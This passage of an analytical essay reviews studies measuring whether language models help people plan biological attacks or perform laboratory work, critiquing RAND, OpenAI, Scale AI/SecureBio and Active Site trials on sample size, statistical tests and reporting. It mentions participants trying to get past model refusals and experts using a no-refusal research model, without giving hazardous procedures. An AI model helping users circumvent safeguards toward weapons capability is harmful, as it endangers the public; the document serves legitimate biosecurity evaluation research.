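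The scores don't show whether a moderate improvement would matter. Mouton and colleagues defined a meaningful advantage as useful information that an attacker could not readily get elsewhere, but they did not say how many points on the judges' scale that would correspond to. Nor does anyone know how a point on the scale relates to the chance that an attack succeeds. Raising a plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3 might double its chance of success, or it might change nothing because the plan would fail either way.

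Comparing average scores can also miss the best plans, which are the most dangerous. The highest-scoring ordinary team had access to a model, but eight of the twelve ordinary teams did, so this would happen by chance two times out of three.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. They estimate that the study could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Both estimates are a little optimistic. A measured difference of 1.0 would barely be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss a true effect of 1.0 about half the time. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

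For the second estimate, ten times as many teams would shrink the standard error by a factor of about 3.2 and raise the t-value from 0.49 to about 1.55, still below the value of nearly 2 needed for significance. Reaching that value would take about sixteen times as many teams, or nearly 200, and detecting the effect reliably would take about twice that number.

Two hundred teams working up to 240 hours each would need up to 48,000 hours of researchers' time. RAND's twelve ordinary teams spent up to 2,880 hours to produce twelve scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recognises that cost forces evaluators to limit their samples, and asks them not to overstate small studies. OpenAI, which published its own study within a week, had participants work alone, so each person supplied a score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a later,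 larger study that used teams, a randomised trial with 527 red teams and double-blind marking. It covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

Mouton and colleagues also suggest ways to get more from each team. Organisers could provide background information at the start and give narrower instructions, so that teams differed less for reasons unrelated to AI. The judges could skip most of the discussion, since they had largely agreed from the outset. In another RAND publication, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried automatic marking on a different task, which involved written instructions for common laboratory procedures. They say that its accuracy needs a more rigorous study.

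According to the report, a drawback of narrower instructions is that real attackers improvise, while a heavily standardised exercise prepares people for a standard attack. Walsh would also like the existing plans to be used more. Two plans can both score 3 for quite different reasons, and comparing those reasons systematically might show where countermeasures would do the most good.

### How the finding grew

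RAND published an interim report on 16 October 2023, before it could compare the teams. The abstract, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, left the operational impact to future research. The next day, RAND's newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) gave two examples of worrying advice from a model, but left open whether such advice went beyond what was already online. By the final report in January, RAND had an internet-only group for comparison. The report repeats both exchanges, which Mouton and colleagues call "unfortunate", and concludes that such outputs generally mirror what is readily available on the internet.

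The wording of the final result became stronger as it was summarized and reported. Mouton and colleagues write that the models "did not measurably change the operational risk", and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Their key findings go further, stating that attack planning was beyond what the models could assist with. RAND's January newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), says the models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The news site DailyAI (2024) told readers that ChatGPT would tell them nothing they couldn't already Google, although RAND had never said whether ChatGPT was one of the two models.

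Walsh complains that RAND overreached when it publicly claimed that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by groups outside government, because the study examined only plans. He is right, since a chatbot that adds nothing to a written plan might still help someone in a laboratory work out why an experiment has failed. Commenting on the interim report, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had asked whether a would-be attacker with a chatbot would know how to do the hard laboratory work. The study could not settle that question either, because RAND put nobody in a laboratory, although DailyAI wrote that the final report confirmed LeCun's assessment.

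The public versions also left out the uncertainty. They stated that there was no difference, although the study had only failed to find one and an improvement of 0.8 of a point remained possible. The newsletter fairly warned that the technology was still evolving, but this implied that the matter was settled for the models of 2023.

Nearly two years later, RAND published the opposite conclusion about newer models. Brent and McKelvey argued that the models of 2024 do increase the risk. The models had improved, but the method had also changed. Brent and McKelvey tested the models through dialogues, with no comparison group that used only the internet, so nobody can tell how much of the reversal comes from better models and how much from the missing baseline.

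## Running a randomised study of planning and knowledge

RAND's teams could spend seven weeks on a plan, but the study produced only twelve scores, too few to detect a moderate effect. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger study, in which 100 participants worked alone for up to five hours on five short research tasks. All had the internet, and half also had GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). Neither study involved laboratory work.

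### A hundred people, five tasks

Fifty of the participants were experts, with a doctorate in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty, whom OpenAI calls students, had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The students, whose median age was 25, were better educated and more experienced than OpenAI had expected, so it did not draw strong conclusions about students in general.

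Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had also supplied participants for RAND's study, wrote one task for each of five stages: having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Every participant attempted all five in random order, so that practice would not favour one stage. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine their answers into a method for making any one weapon.

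Experts scored each answer from 1 to 10 on three measures. Accuracy meant including the key steps, completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out, and innovation meant finding a new approach. The experts were not told which answers came from people with GPT-4, but they may sometimes have guessed, because answers written with the model tended to be longer. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they had found it.

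If a participant missed an early step, later steps in the same part of the answer earned no points, since in practice the work would have stopped there. Walsh points out that someone who makes one early mistake and gets everything else right could score about the same as someone who knows nothing. He would like researchers to compare the reasons for failure, as with RAND's plans.

OpenAI trained everyone in the GPT-4 groups to question the model well. The experts also got a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. They used it at a secure site after handing over their phones. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. Neither version could browse the web.

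### Small gains, counted two ways

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI judged none of these differences statistically significant. It found no sign that GPT-4 saved time or made the tasks feel easier, and innovation scores were low in every group.

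Completeness scores may have risen partly because the answers were longer. OpenAI notes that people who search the web don't write down every relevant detail they find. A chatbot, by contrast, produces long lists that the user can paste into an answer.

The study doesn't establish that experts benefit more from a chatbot than beginners do, because the experts also used a more helpful version that never refused. Separating the effect of their training from the effect of the model would have required another group of students with this research-only version, which OpenAI gave only to vetted experts.

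Some people with access to GPT-4 never used it, and others used nothing else. OpenAI kept all of them in the analysis, so the scores measure the effect of having access. That was sensible, because dropping the people who didn't use GPT-4 would have undone the random assignment.

An average can hide the most dangerous results, as it could have in RAND's study. In a group of 25, the average rises by one point if everyone improves from 3 to 4, which makes nobody dangerous, but also if five people go from 5 to 10 and the rest stay the same. OpenAI therefore counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, its cut-off for increased concern. Only a 10 strictly meant success, but OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 were worrying too. Hardly anyone reached 9 or 10 except on the first task, and a cut-off of 7 gave similar results to 8.

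On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant. For the stage of preparing an agent for use, 4 of 25 experts reached 8 with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 did without it. If the same five experts would have passed with or without the model, a random split would still put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time. A cut-off is more relevant than an average, but so few people reach it that even a fourfold difference could be luck.

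### The dispute over many comparisons

OpenAI's main finding was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied online that the results should worry people and that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical test.

Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 comparisons between people with and without GPT-4. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 such tests would produce two or three false positives on average. To guard against this, OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.1 per cent for each one.

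A stricter standard also makes real effects harder to find. With 25 people in each group, a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread) passes the 5 per cent standard, but the difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations to pass the 0.1 per cent standard. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects.

Marcus argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search many results for anything striking. He said OpenAI had an obvious main question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could answer it with a single test. OpenAI had already conceded much of this in a footnote, writing that the difference would be statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. It gave no p-value and did not specify whether it meant the experts, the students or both.

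Marcus is right that the uncorrected test of total accuracy should have been in the headline, with the correction kept for claims about particular tasks. Accuracy was hardly an obscure choice, since OpenAI's own headline is about accuracy. OpenAI also wrote that in this field a missed danger could be far worse than a false alarm, yet the correction prevents false alarms by making real effects easier to miss. There is still a case for the correction, because OpenAI reported dozens of comparisons, and unless researchers name their main test beforehand, anyone can pick the best of 50 results and call it the main question. Marcus himself asked for a larger follow-up with one test registered in advance.

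Some of his other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compares to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the five results are not independent. If luck put slightly abler people in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on all five. He also suggests that GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed at the fourth stage. That figure compares four people with one, and he chose the stage after seeing the results, which the correction is meant to discourage.

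The footnote does allow a rough estimate of how large the effect might be. If it refers to the experts, then their gain of 0.88 points was at least 1.68 standard errors above zero, the least that OpenAI's kind of test would count as significant. The standard error was therefore at most about 0.52 points, and a 90 per cent range for the true gain lies somewhere within

0.88 ± (1.68 × 0.52), or roughly 0 to 1.8 points.

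So "at most" is the least supported part of OpenAI's conclusion. A gain of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale might not be mild, and OpenAI said nobody yet knew what size of gain would be dangerous. Later summaries left out these doubts. In their review of the field, Peppin and colleagues list the study as finding no statistically significant uplift.

### Newer models and up to 13 hours

Two years later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where "in silico" means on a computer. Most of the team came from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, though some had tested or prompted language models before.

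Ten of the participants came mostly from non-STEM fields such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, they worked through about 200 questions from six question sets. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. They did three coding tasks of up to five hours each and a virology design task of up to 13 hours.

Without AI, participants could search the internet but had to avoid even the AI summaries that Google shows above its results. With AI, they could also use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could compare the models' answers and use a tool that searched the web and wrote a research report.

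The programmers were randomly assigned a task and condition. The other ten participants alternated, doing one question with AI and the next without. Each of them therefore served as their own comparison, which matters in a group of ten because one unusually able person could distort the result. But they knew which condition came next, and they picked their questions from a shared sheet, under a rule that sent them to whichever set had the fewest answers. They could have inflated the measured effect by saving easier-looking questions for their AI turns. Any use of what they had learned from the AI on the next question would have reduced the effect. Randomising the condition for each question would have removed the first problem while still comparing people with themselves.

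Neither problem seems large enough to explain away the result. A more serious limitation is the narrow range of novices, since nearly 400 answers to the question sets came from only ten people. The answers do cover a wide range of biology questions.

### Is that four times more accurate?

Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. After a statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as novices being "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 per cent range of 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and most readers will take it for a ratio of success rates, or risk ratio. From the rounded percentages,

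risk ratio = 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4.

Odds compare successes with failures. At 17 per cent there are 17 successes for every 83 failures, and at 5 per cent there are 5 for every 95, so

odds ratio = (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 3.9.

Rounding probably explains the gap between 3.9 and 4.16, because "over 17" may be close to 18, and 18 per cent against 5 gives an odds ratio of 4.17. Anyone who knows the baseline rate can convert one ratio into the other:

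risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − baseline + baseline × odds ratio).

With a baseline of 5 per cent, the published range of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes a risk ratio of about 2.4 to 5.3. The same odds ratio means something quite different where people already succeed more often:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI, if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
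| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

"More than three times as accurate" would have been a fair headline. The error is modest because success was rare, but it would be serious if someone applied the 4.16 to a task that half of people can already do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* already repeats the error, listing the figure as a 4.16-fold "accuracy uplift" in a table of earlier studies.

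Zhang and colleagues also say the most extreme case was a roughly fourfold rise, from 0.104 to 0.413, on a set of questions about human pathogens. But their figures show a larger, more than fivefold rise, from 0.051 to 0.277, on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that a multiplier sounds impressive, but 17 per cent is still a low level of competence. Reporting both percentages would have been more informative than the ratio. But experts also found the questions hard, scoring 0.222 on the virology questions and 0.310 on the pathogen questions. Many of the questions required identifying every correct statement in a list, and the main score gave no credit for partly correct answers.

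### Experts, unaided models and a flat result

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the question sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Scale AI repeats this result in its public summary. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half, so the comparison was uneven. The result is still remarkable, because it suggests that a novice with AI and plenty of time can match a hurried expert without AI.

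The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.492, experts 0.325 and novices with AI 0.253. A novice who copied a good model's answer would have beaten one who tried to improve on it. Novices could not easily tell which answers were good. Most tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. When completely confident, participants with AI averaged only about 0.45, and those without it about 0.35. If users learn to choose and trust the right answers, the same models could give novices more uplift than a trial measures today.

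The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues think the exchange between person and model adds something on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that set early. Even so, the scores are weak evidence that people improve on models.

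On the 13-hour virology task, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, which was not a significant difference. The organisers had given every participant the published paper behind the task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to add because participants could read the paper instead of searching for the information. If so, AI helped mainly by finding the right knowledge, and someone who already has the right paper may gain little from it.

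That reading is plausible, but a study of 15 people can't establish it. With seven or eight in each group, a difference would have to exceed about 1.1 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The organisers also left part of the instructions out of the participants' version, which made the participants' scores hard to compare with those of models working alone. But the omission can't explain the lack of a gain, because both groups got the same incomplete instructions.

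The abstract states the study's most alarming figure more strongly than the body of the paper does. It reports that 89.6 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, by their own account, while the body reports only that 89.6 per cent gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments. That figure would include anyone who met a refusal but didn't write about it. Language models sorted the comments, and they also recorded refusals for 22 per cent of participants in the condition without AI, who had no model to refuse them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. To test that, they would have needed to count refusals in the chat logs or give some participants models without safeguards, as Gopal and colleagues did at the MIT hackathon.

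### Why the two results are not a trend

The headline result for chatbots went from "at most a mild uplift" to "4.16× more accurate" in two years. The models improved in that time, but almost everything else about the experiment changed as well.

| | OpenAI | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, without web access | Several models from 2025, with a web research tool |
| Refusals | Removed for experts only | Left in place |
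| Participants | 50 biology experts, 50 people with some biology | 57 biology novices |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47, alternating for 10 |
| Time per task | About 20 to 30 minutes taken | Limits from 1.5 to 13 hours |
| Tasks | Five written tasks on the stages of an attack | Six question sets, three coding tasks, one design task |
| Main score | Points out of 10 | Mostly the share of fully correct answers |

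Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that the measured effect of AI depends on how long participants work. On most task sets, the scores of people with AI kept rising as they worked, while the scores of people without it barely changed. If the researchers had stopped everyone after half an hour, they would probably have measured a smaller effect with the same models.

The choice of tasks may matter even more. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants found dangerous material through an ordinary search, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to stop people. If a search engine can answer a question, a chatbot can add little. Zhang and colleagues' participants scored about 5 per cent with the internet alone, which left the chatbots far more room to help. Measured uplift therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, and a researcher could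 raise or lower it by choosing questions that are harder or easier to answer with a search engine. Nothing suggests that either team did this on purpose.

There is also no way to convert 0.88 points out of 10 into a share of correct answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that tests of advanced AI have virtually no established standards of best practice, and that organisations define uplift differently. Some count any improvement in human performance, while others count only help with harmful tasks.

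To measure a trend, researchers would have to recruit one pool of novices and randomly assign them to use the internet alone, an old model or a new one, with the same tasks and time limits. Including a GPT-4 group in the 2026 study would have shown how much of the gain came from newer models. OpenAI says it wanted a study it could repeat, and repeating it with a new model would also help if it included a new internet-only group, since search engines and the web change too.

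### What nobody outside can check

OpenAI published its scores but withheld its full list of tasks and the marking guide. A good task describes what an attacker would need to know, and a good marking guide contains the correct answer, so publishing either could reveal the information the study was meant to protect. OpenAI also kept the sample small, partly to limit how many people spent an afternoon learning about biological weapons. All participants had passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. The small sample reduced the study's statistical power, leaving it unable to settle the dispute over significance.

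Marcus could criticise the statistics because the numbers were public, but he couldn't check whether an answer that scored 8 would have worked, or whether the markers had rewarded length. He had to accept the cut-off "for the sake of argument". Outsiders can also easily get basic facts about the design wrong. Walsh wrote that the study used a single threat scenario, whereas OpenAI says each task involved a different agent and process.

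Publishing the questions also causes problems. Zhang and colleagues used both public and private question sets, and the only questions participants found online were public ones. Developers may also train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, after which a high score no longer proves much.

Developers can allow some outside checking without publishing everything. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share test details with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Many such reports give outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for them. Researchers can also register their main comparison in advance, which reveals nothing dangerous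 and would have prevented most of the argument between Marcus and OpenAI.

Walsh points out that a company paying for a study of its own model has an apparent conflict of interest. Better reporting can't fix this, and an independent institute doesn't automatically get access to an unreleased model or to one that never refuses. RAND had to test models with their refusals in place, while OpenAI, which was testing its own product, could remove them.

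## Running a randomised trial in a laboratory

The studies by RAND, OpenAI and Zhang and colleagues involved no laboratory work, so they could not settle the dispute over tacit knowledge. Testing whether a chatbot can coach a beginner through laboratory work requires a laboratory, harmless materials and many beginners willing to spend weeks on experiments that may fail.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

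Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, made one of the first attempts. In July 2024, its researchers began working with OpenAI to see how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study there, for which OpenAI supplied the models. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. The study randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1.

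Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Laboratory tests found the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without it. If the same four people would have finished on the first attempt with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26 per cent of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

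Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more by watching volunteers use the models. In an early version of the study, a model with video and voice gave repeated instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The later model rarely did this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The team concluded from such observations that formal significance tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail how people use the model and where they go wrong.

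A p-value would not have revealed the red button, but description alone can't show whether people with a model get further than similar people without one, which is what most readers of an uplift study want to know. The team also advised choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, since an easy task leaves no room for improvement. This advice is sensible up to a point, but the task in the next trial was too hard.

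### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, 156 hours in all. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

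A novice was someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population, so the group was not representative of the public.

The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants first had to use a pipette accurately. The next three, the "core" tasks, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot copy itself and doesn't cause disease. The last task was to measure a sample of RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

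The organisers gave participants no training except in safety and the general use of chatbots. They stated a goal for each task and provided a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. Participants had to work out the procedure themselves and could try as often as they liked. Written procedures would have given the internet group some of the help a chatbot can provide, which may have happened in the longest task set by Zhang and colleagues.

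To keep the baseline free of AI, the organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. Participants could read online forums but not post. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted occasional use of AI, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Because the filters were off and the tasks were harmless, refusals are a much less likely explanation for a weak result than they were in RAND's study. Everyone took the four-hour chatbot course before being randomly assigned to a group, so the groups started with the same training.

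Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code names, and staff tested the two groups' samples in mixed batches, relying mostly on instruments. These measures are an advantage over OpenAI's study, whose markers may sometimes have guessed who had used GPT-4.

Hong and colleagues also registered their main comparison, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, before the trial began. Marcus had asked for this kind of commitment in his dispute with OpenAI. They later replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They also cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They made both changes before they knew which results belonged to which group, so they could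 not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

The Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, paid for the trial. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on an advisory board that authorised publication, and employees of several AI companies helped with design and operations. Nothing suggests that any of them influenced the result, and the trial's public registration would have made an unwelcome result hard to hide.

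### Nine people finish

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, and so did five people without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
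| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row is the registered main result. Its risk ratio of 0.79 means that people with AI finished about four-fifths as often as people without it, but the range around that figure is so wide that the true effect of AI could be to reduce the completion rate sharply or to more than double it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result when so few people finish. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

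The cell task gave the most encouraging result for AI, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This came from a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. The more common two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would give roughly 0.1. Hong and colleagues ran one-sided tests on four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any task, four independent tests would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one P value of 0.059 or lower.

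Other evidence from the same task makes luck a less likely explanation, so AI probably did help novices keep cells alive. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without it, a significant difference. Leaving out the absentees probably did not bias this comparison much, because the two groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12.

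This was also the task that many people expected to depend on learning from a mentor, yet more than half the internet group managed it without a mentor or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues write that this success rate was much higher than anticipated. Although they made a mistake elsewhere in their planning, they had assumed a rate of 53 per cent for this task, almost exactly the actual rate.

### A trial that could miss a doubling

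Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90 per cent power. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a gap wide enough to detect with about 75 people in each group. They were furthest off on assembling DNA, which they assumed 58.5 per cent of people would manage without AI and 85.5 per cent with it. Fewer than one in five people in either group managed it.

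Because so few people finished, only a very large effect could have reached statistical significance. Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 finishers, or 17 per cent of its members, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2. An odds ratio of 2 would have raised the share of finishers from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent. If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the organisers would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

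"No significant difference" therefore means that the data are compatible with no effect, not that there was no uplift. The range shows which other effects are compatible with the data. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in the same month as the trial's results, said that language models "didn't significantly help". That is accurate, but a reader who takes "significantly" in its everyday sense will conclude that the trial showed AI to be of little use.

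The trial ruled out the gain its planners had expected in percentage points, but not the gain they had expected as a ratio. They had expected AI to raise the success rate by 21.6 percentage points, and the 95 per cent range runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. They had also expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.1, which the trial does not rule out because the range for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. The two measures lead to different conclusions because the baseline success rate was much lower than the planners had assumed.

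The difference in percentage points measures how many more novices succeeded within eight weeks, and it is fairly reassuring. It is a less reliable guide to the risk from attackers who have a year, because more time would probably raise the baseline, and doubling a higher baseline would mean many more people succeeding.

### The forecasters were wrong about both groups

Others shared the planners' optimism. In a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before they could know it. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish.

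Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. The superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking could partly be luck, but it is surprising that people who know this work expected nearly a third of untrained students to teach themselves three such tasks from the internet. Perhaps they have forgotten how much they once had to learn, which would fit Ouagrham-Gormley's point that people may not know what they know. This is a reason to be wary when experts estimate from a chat log how far the advice would take a beginner.

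Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who replied a second time, after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their median would be 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of participants finished with AI and 5 per cent without it. So the respondents treat a novice's laboratory skill as relevant, but expect a fivefold gain in it to raise the overall risk by much less than fivefold.

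### Getting further without finishing

Most participants failed, and counting only those who finished would not distinguish someone who gave up on the first day from someone who failed at the last step. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after the pipette exercise into 22 steps. Except for the final step of assembling DNA, each step was reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group.

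The AI group led at 21 of the 22 steps, but the steps are not separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to last until the end. The same people also worked on all four tasks. A statistical model that treats each task as a sequence gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. That is decent evidence of some help, but far weaker than leads at 21 of 22 independent steps would be.

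The results for the partial goals that Hong and colleagues had registered in advance were similar but weaker. The AI group did better on three of the four, and on the virus task ten people in each group reached the goal. None of the differences was statistically significant.

To get more out of the small numbers, the team also fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about what effects are plausible and updates them with the data. The model combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. For a "typical" task of this kind, the team estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. The team designed this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered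 test. It is still the best single summary of the data, because the registered test counts only the nine people who finished.

By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper end of the range for the main result, the ratio for completing all three core tasks, which was calculated from those nine people. The earlier 2.62 is a limit on the ratio for one hypothetical task and comes from the model.

Hong and colleagues say the model likely rules out effects above 2.62 on a typical task. AI could still make a novice more than 2.62 times as likely to succeed at the whole job, because the ratios for successive stages multiply. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, the combined ratio would be 2.9. At 2.62 for each stage, it would be 18.

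A factor of eighteen is far too high for this trial. More than half the internet group kept the cells alive, so AI could not have doubled that rate. Able people also tend to succeed at several tasks with or without AI. The model accounts for both facts, and its estimate for the three core tasks together, 1.32 with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, is the figure to use for this sequence. The trial sets no upper limit for a longer pathway that includes untested stages.

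### Where the chatbots let people down

People in the AI group did use the tool, sending an average of 23 messages a day. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for keeping cells alive. Assembling DNA required exact sequences and the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they identified the correct materials at about the same rate as those without it. Joe Torres, a senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

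Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants who used the AI more did not do significantly better with the cells, but people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a benefit. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a chatbot identify the problem. Better elicitation might have produced more uplift from the same models, but the trial can't show how much.

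The trial's results are compatible with those of the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI models from the same year more than tripled novices' accuracy. A novice can copy a correct answer into a form without understanding it, but at the bench a single wrong item can ruin a week's work.

### Reassurance or warning

Torres says the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, the other senior author, focused on a different part of the trial, telling Hindustan Times that the success of any novices at all should not be dismissed.

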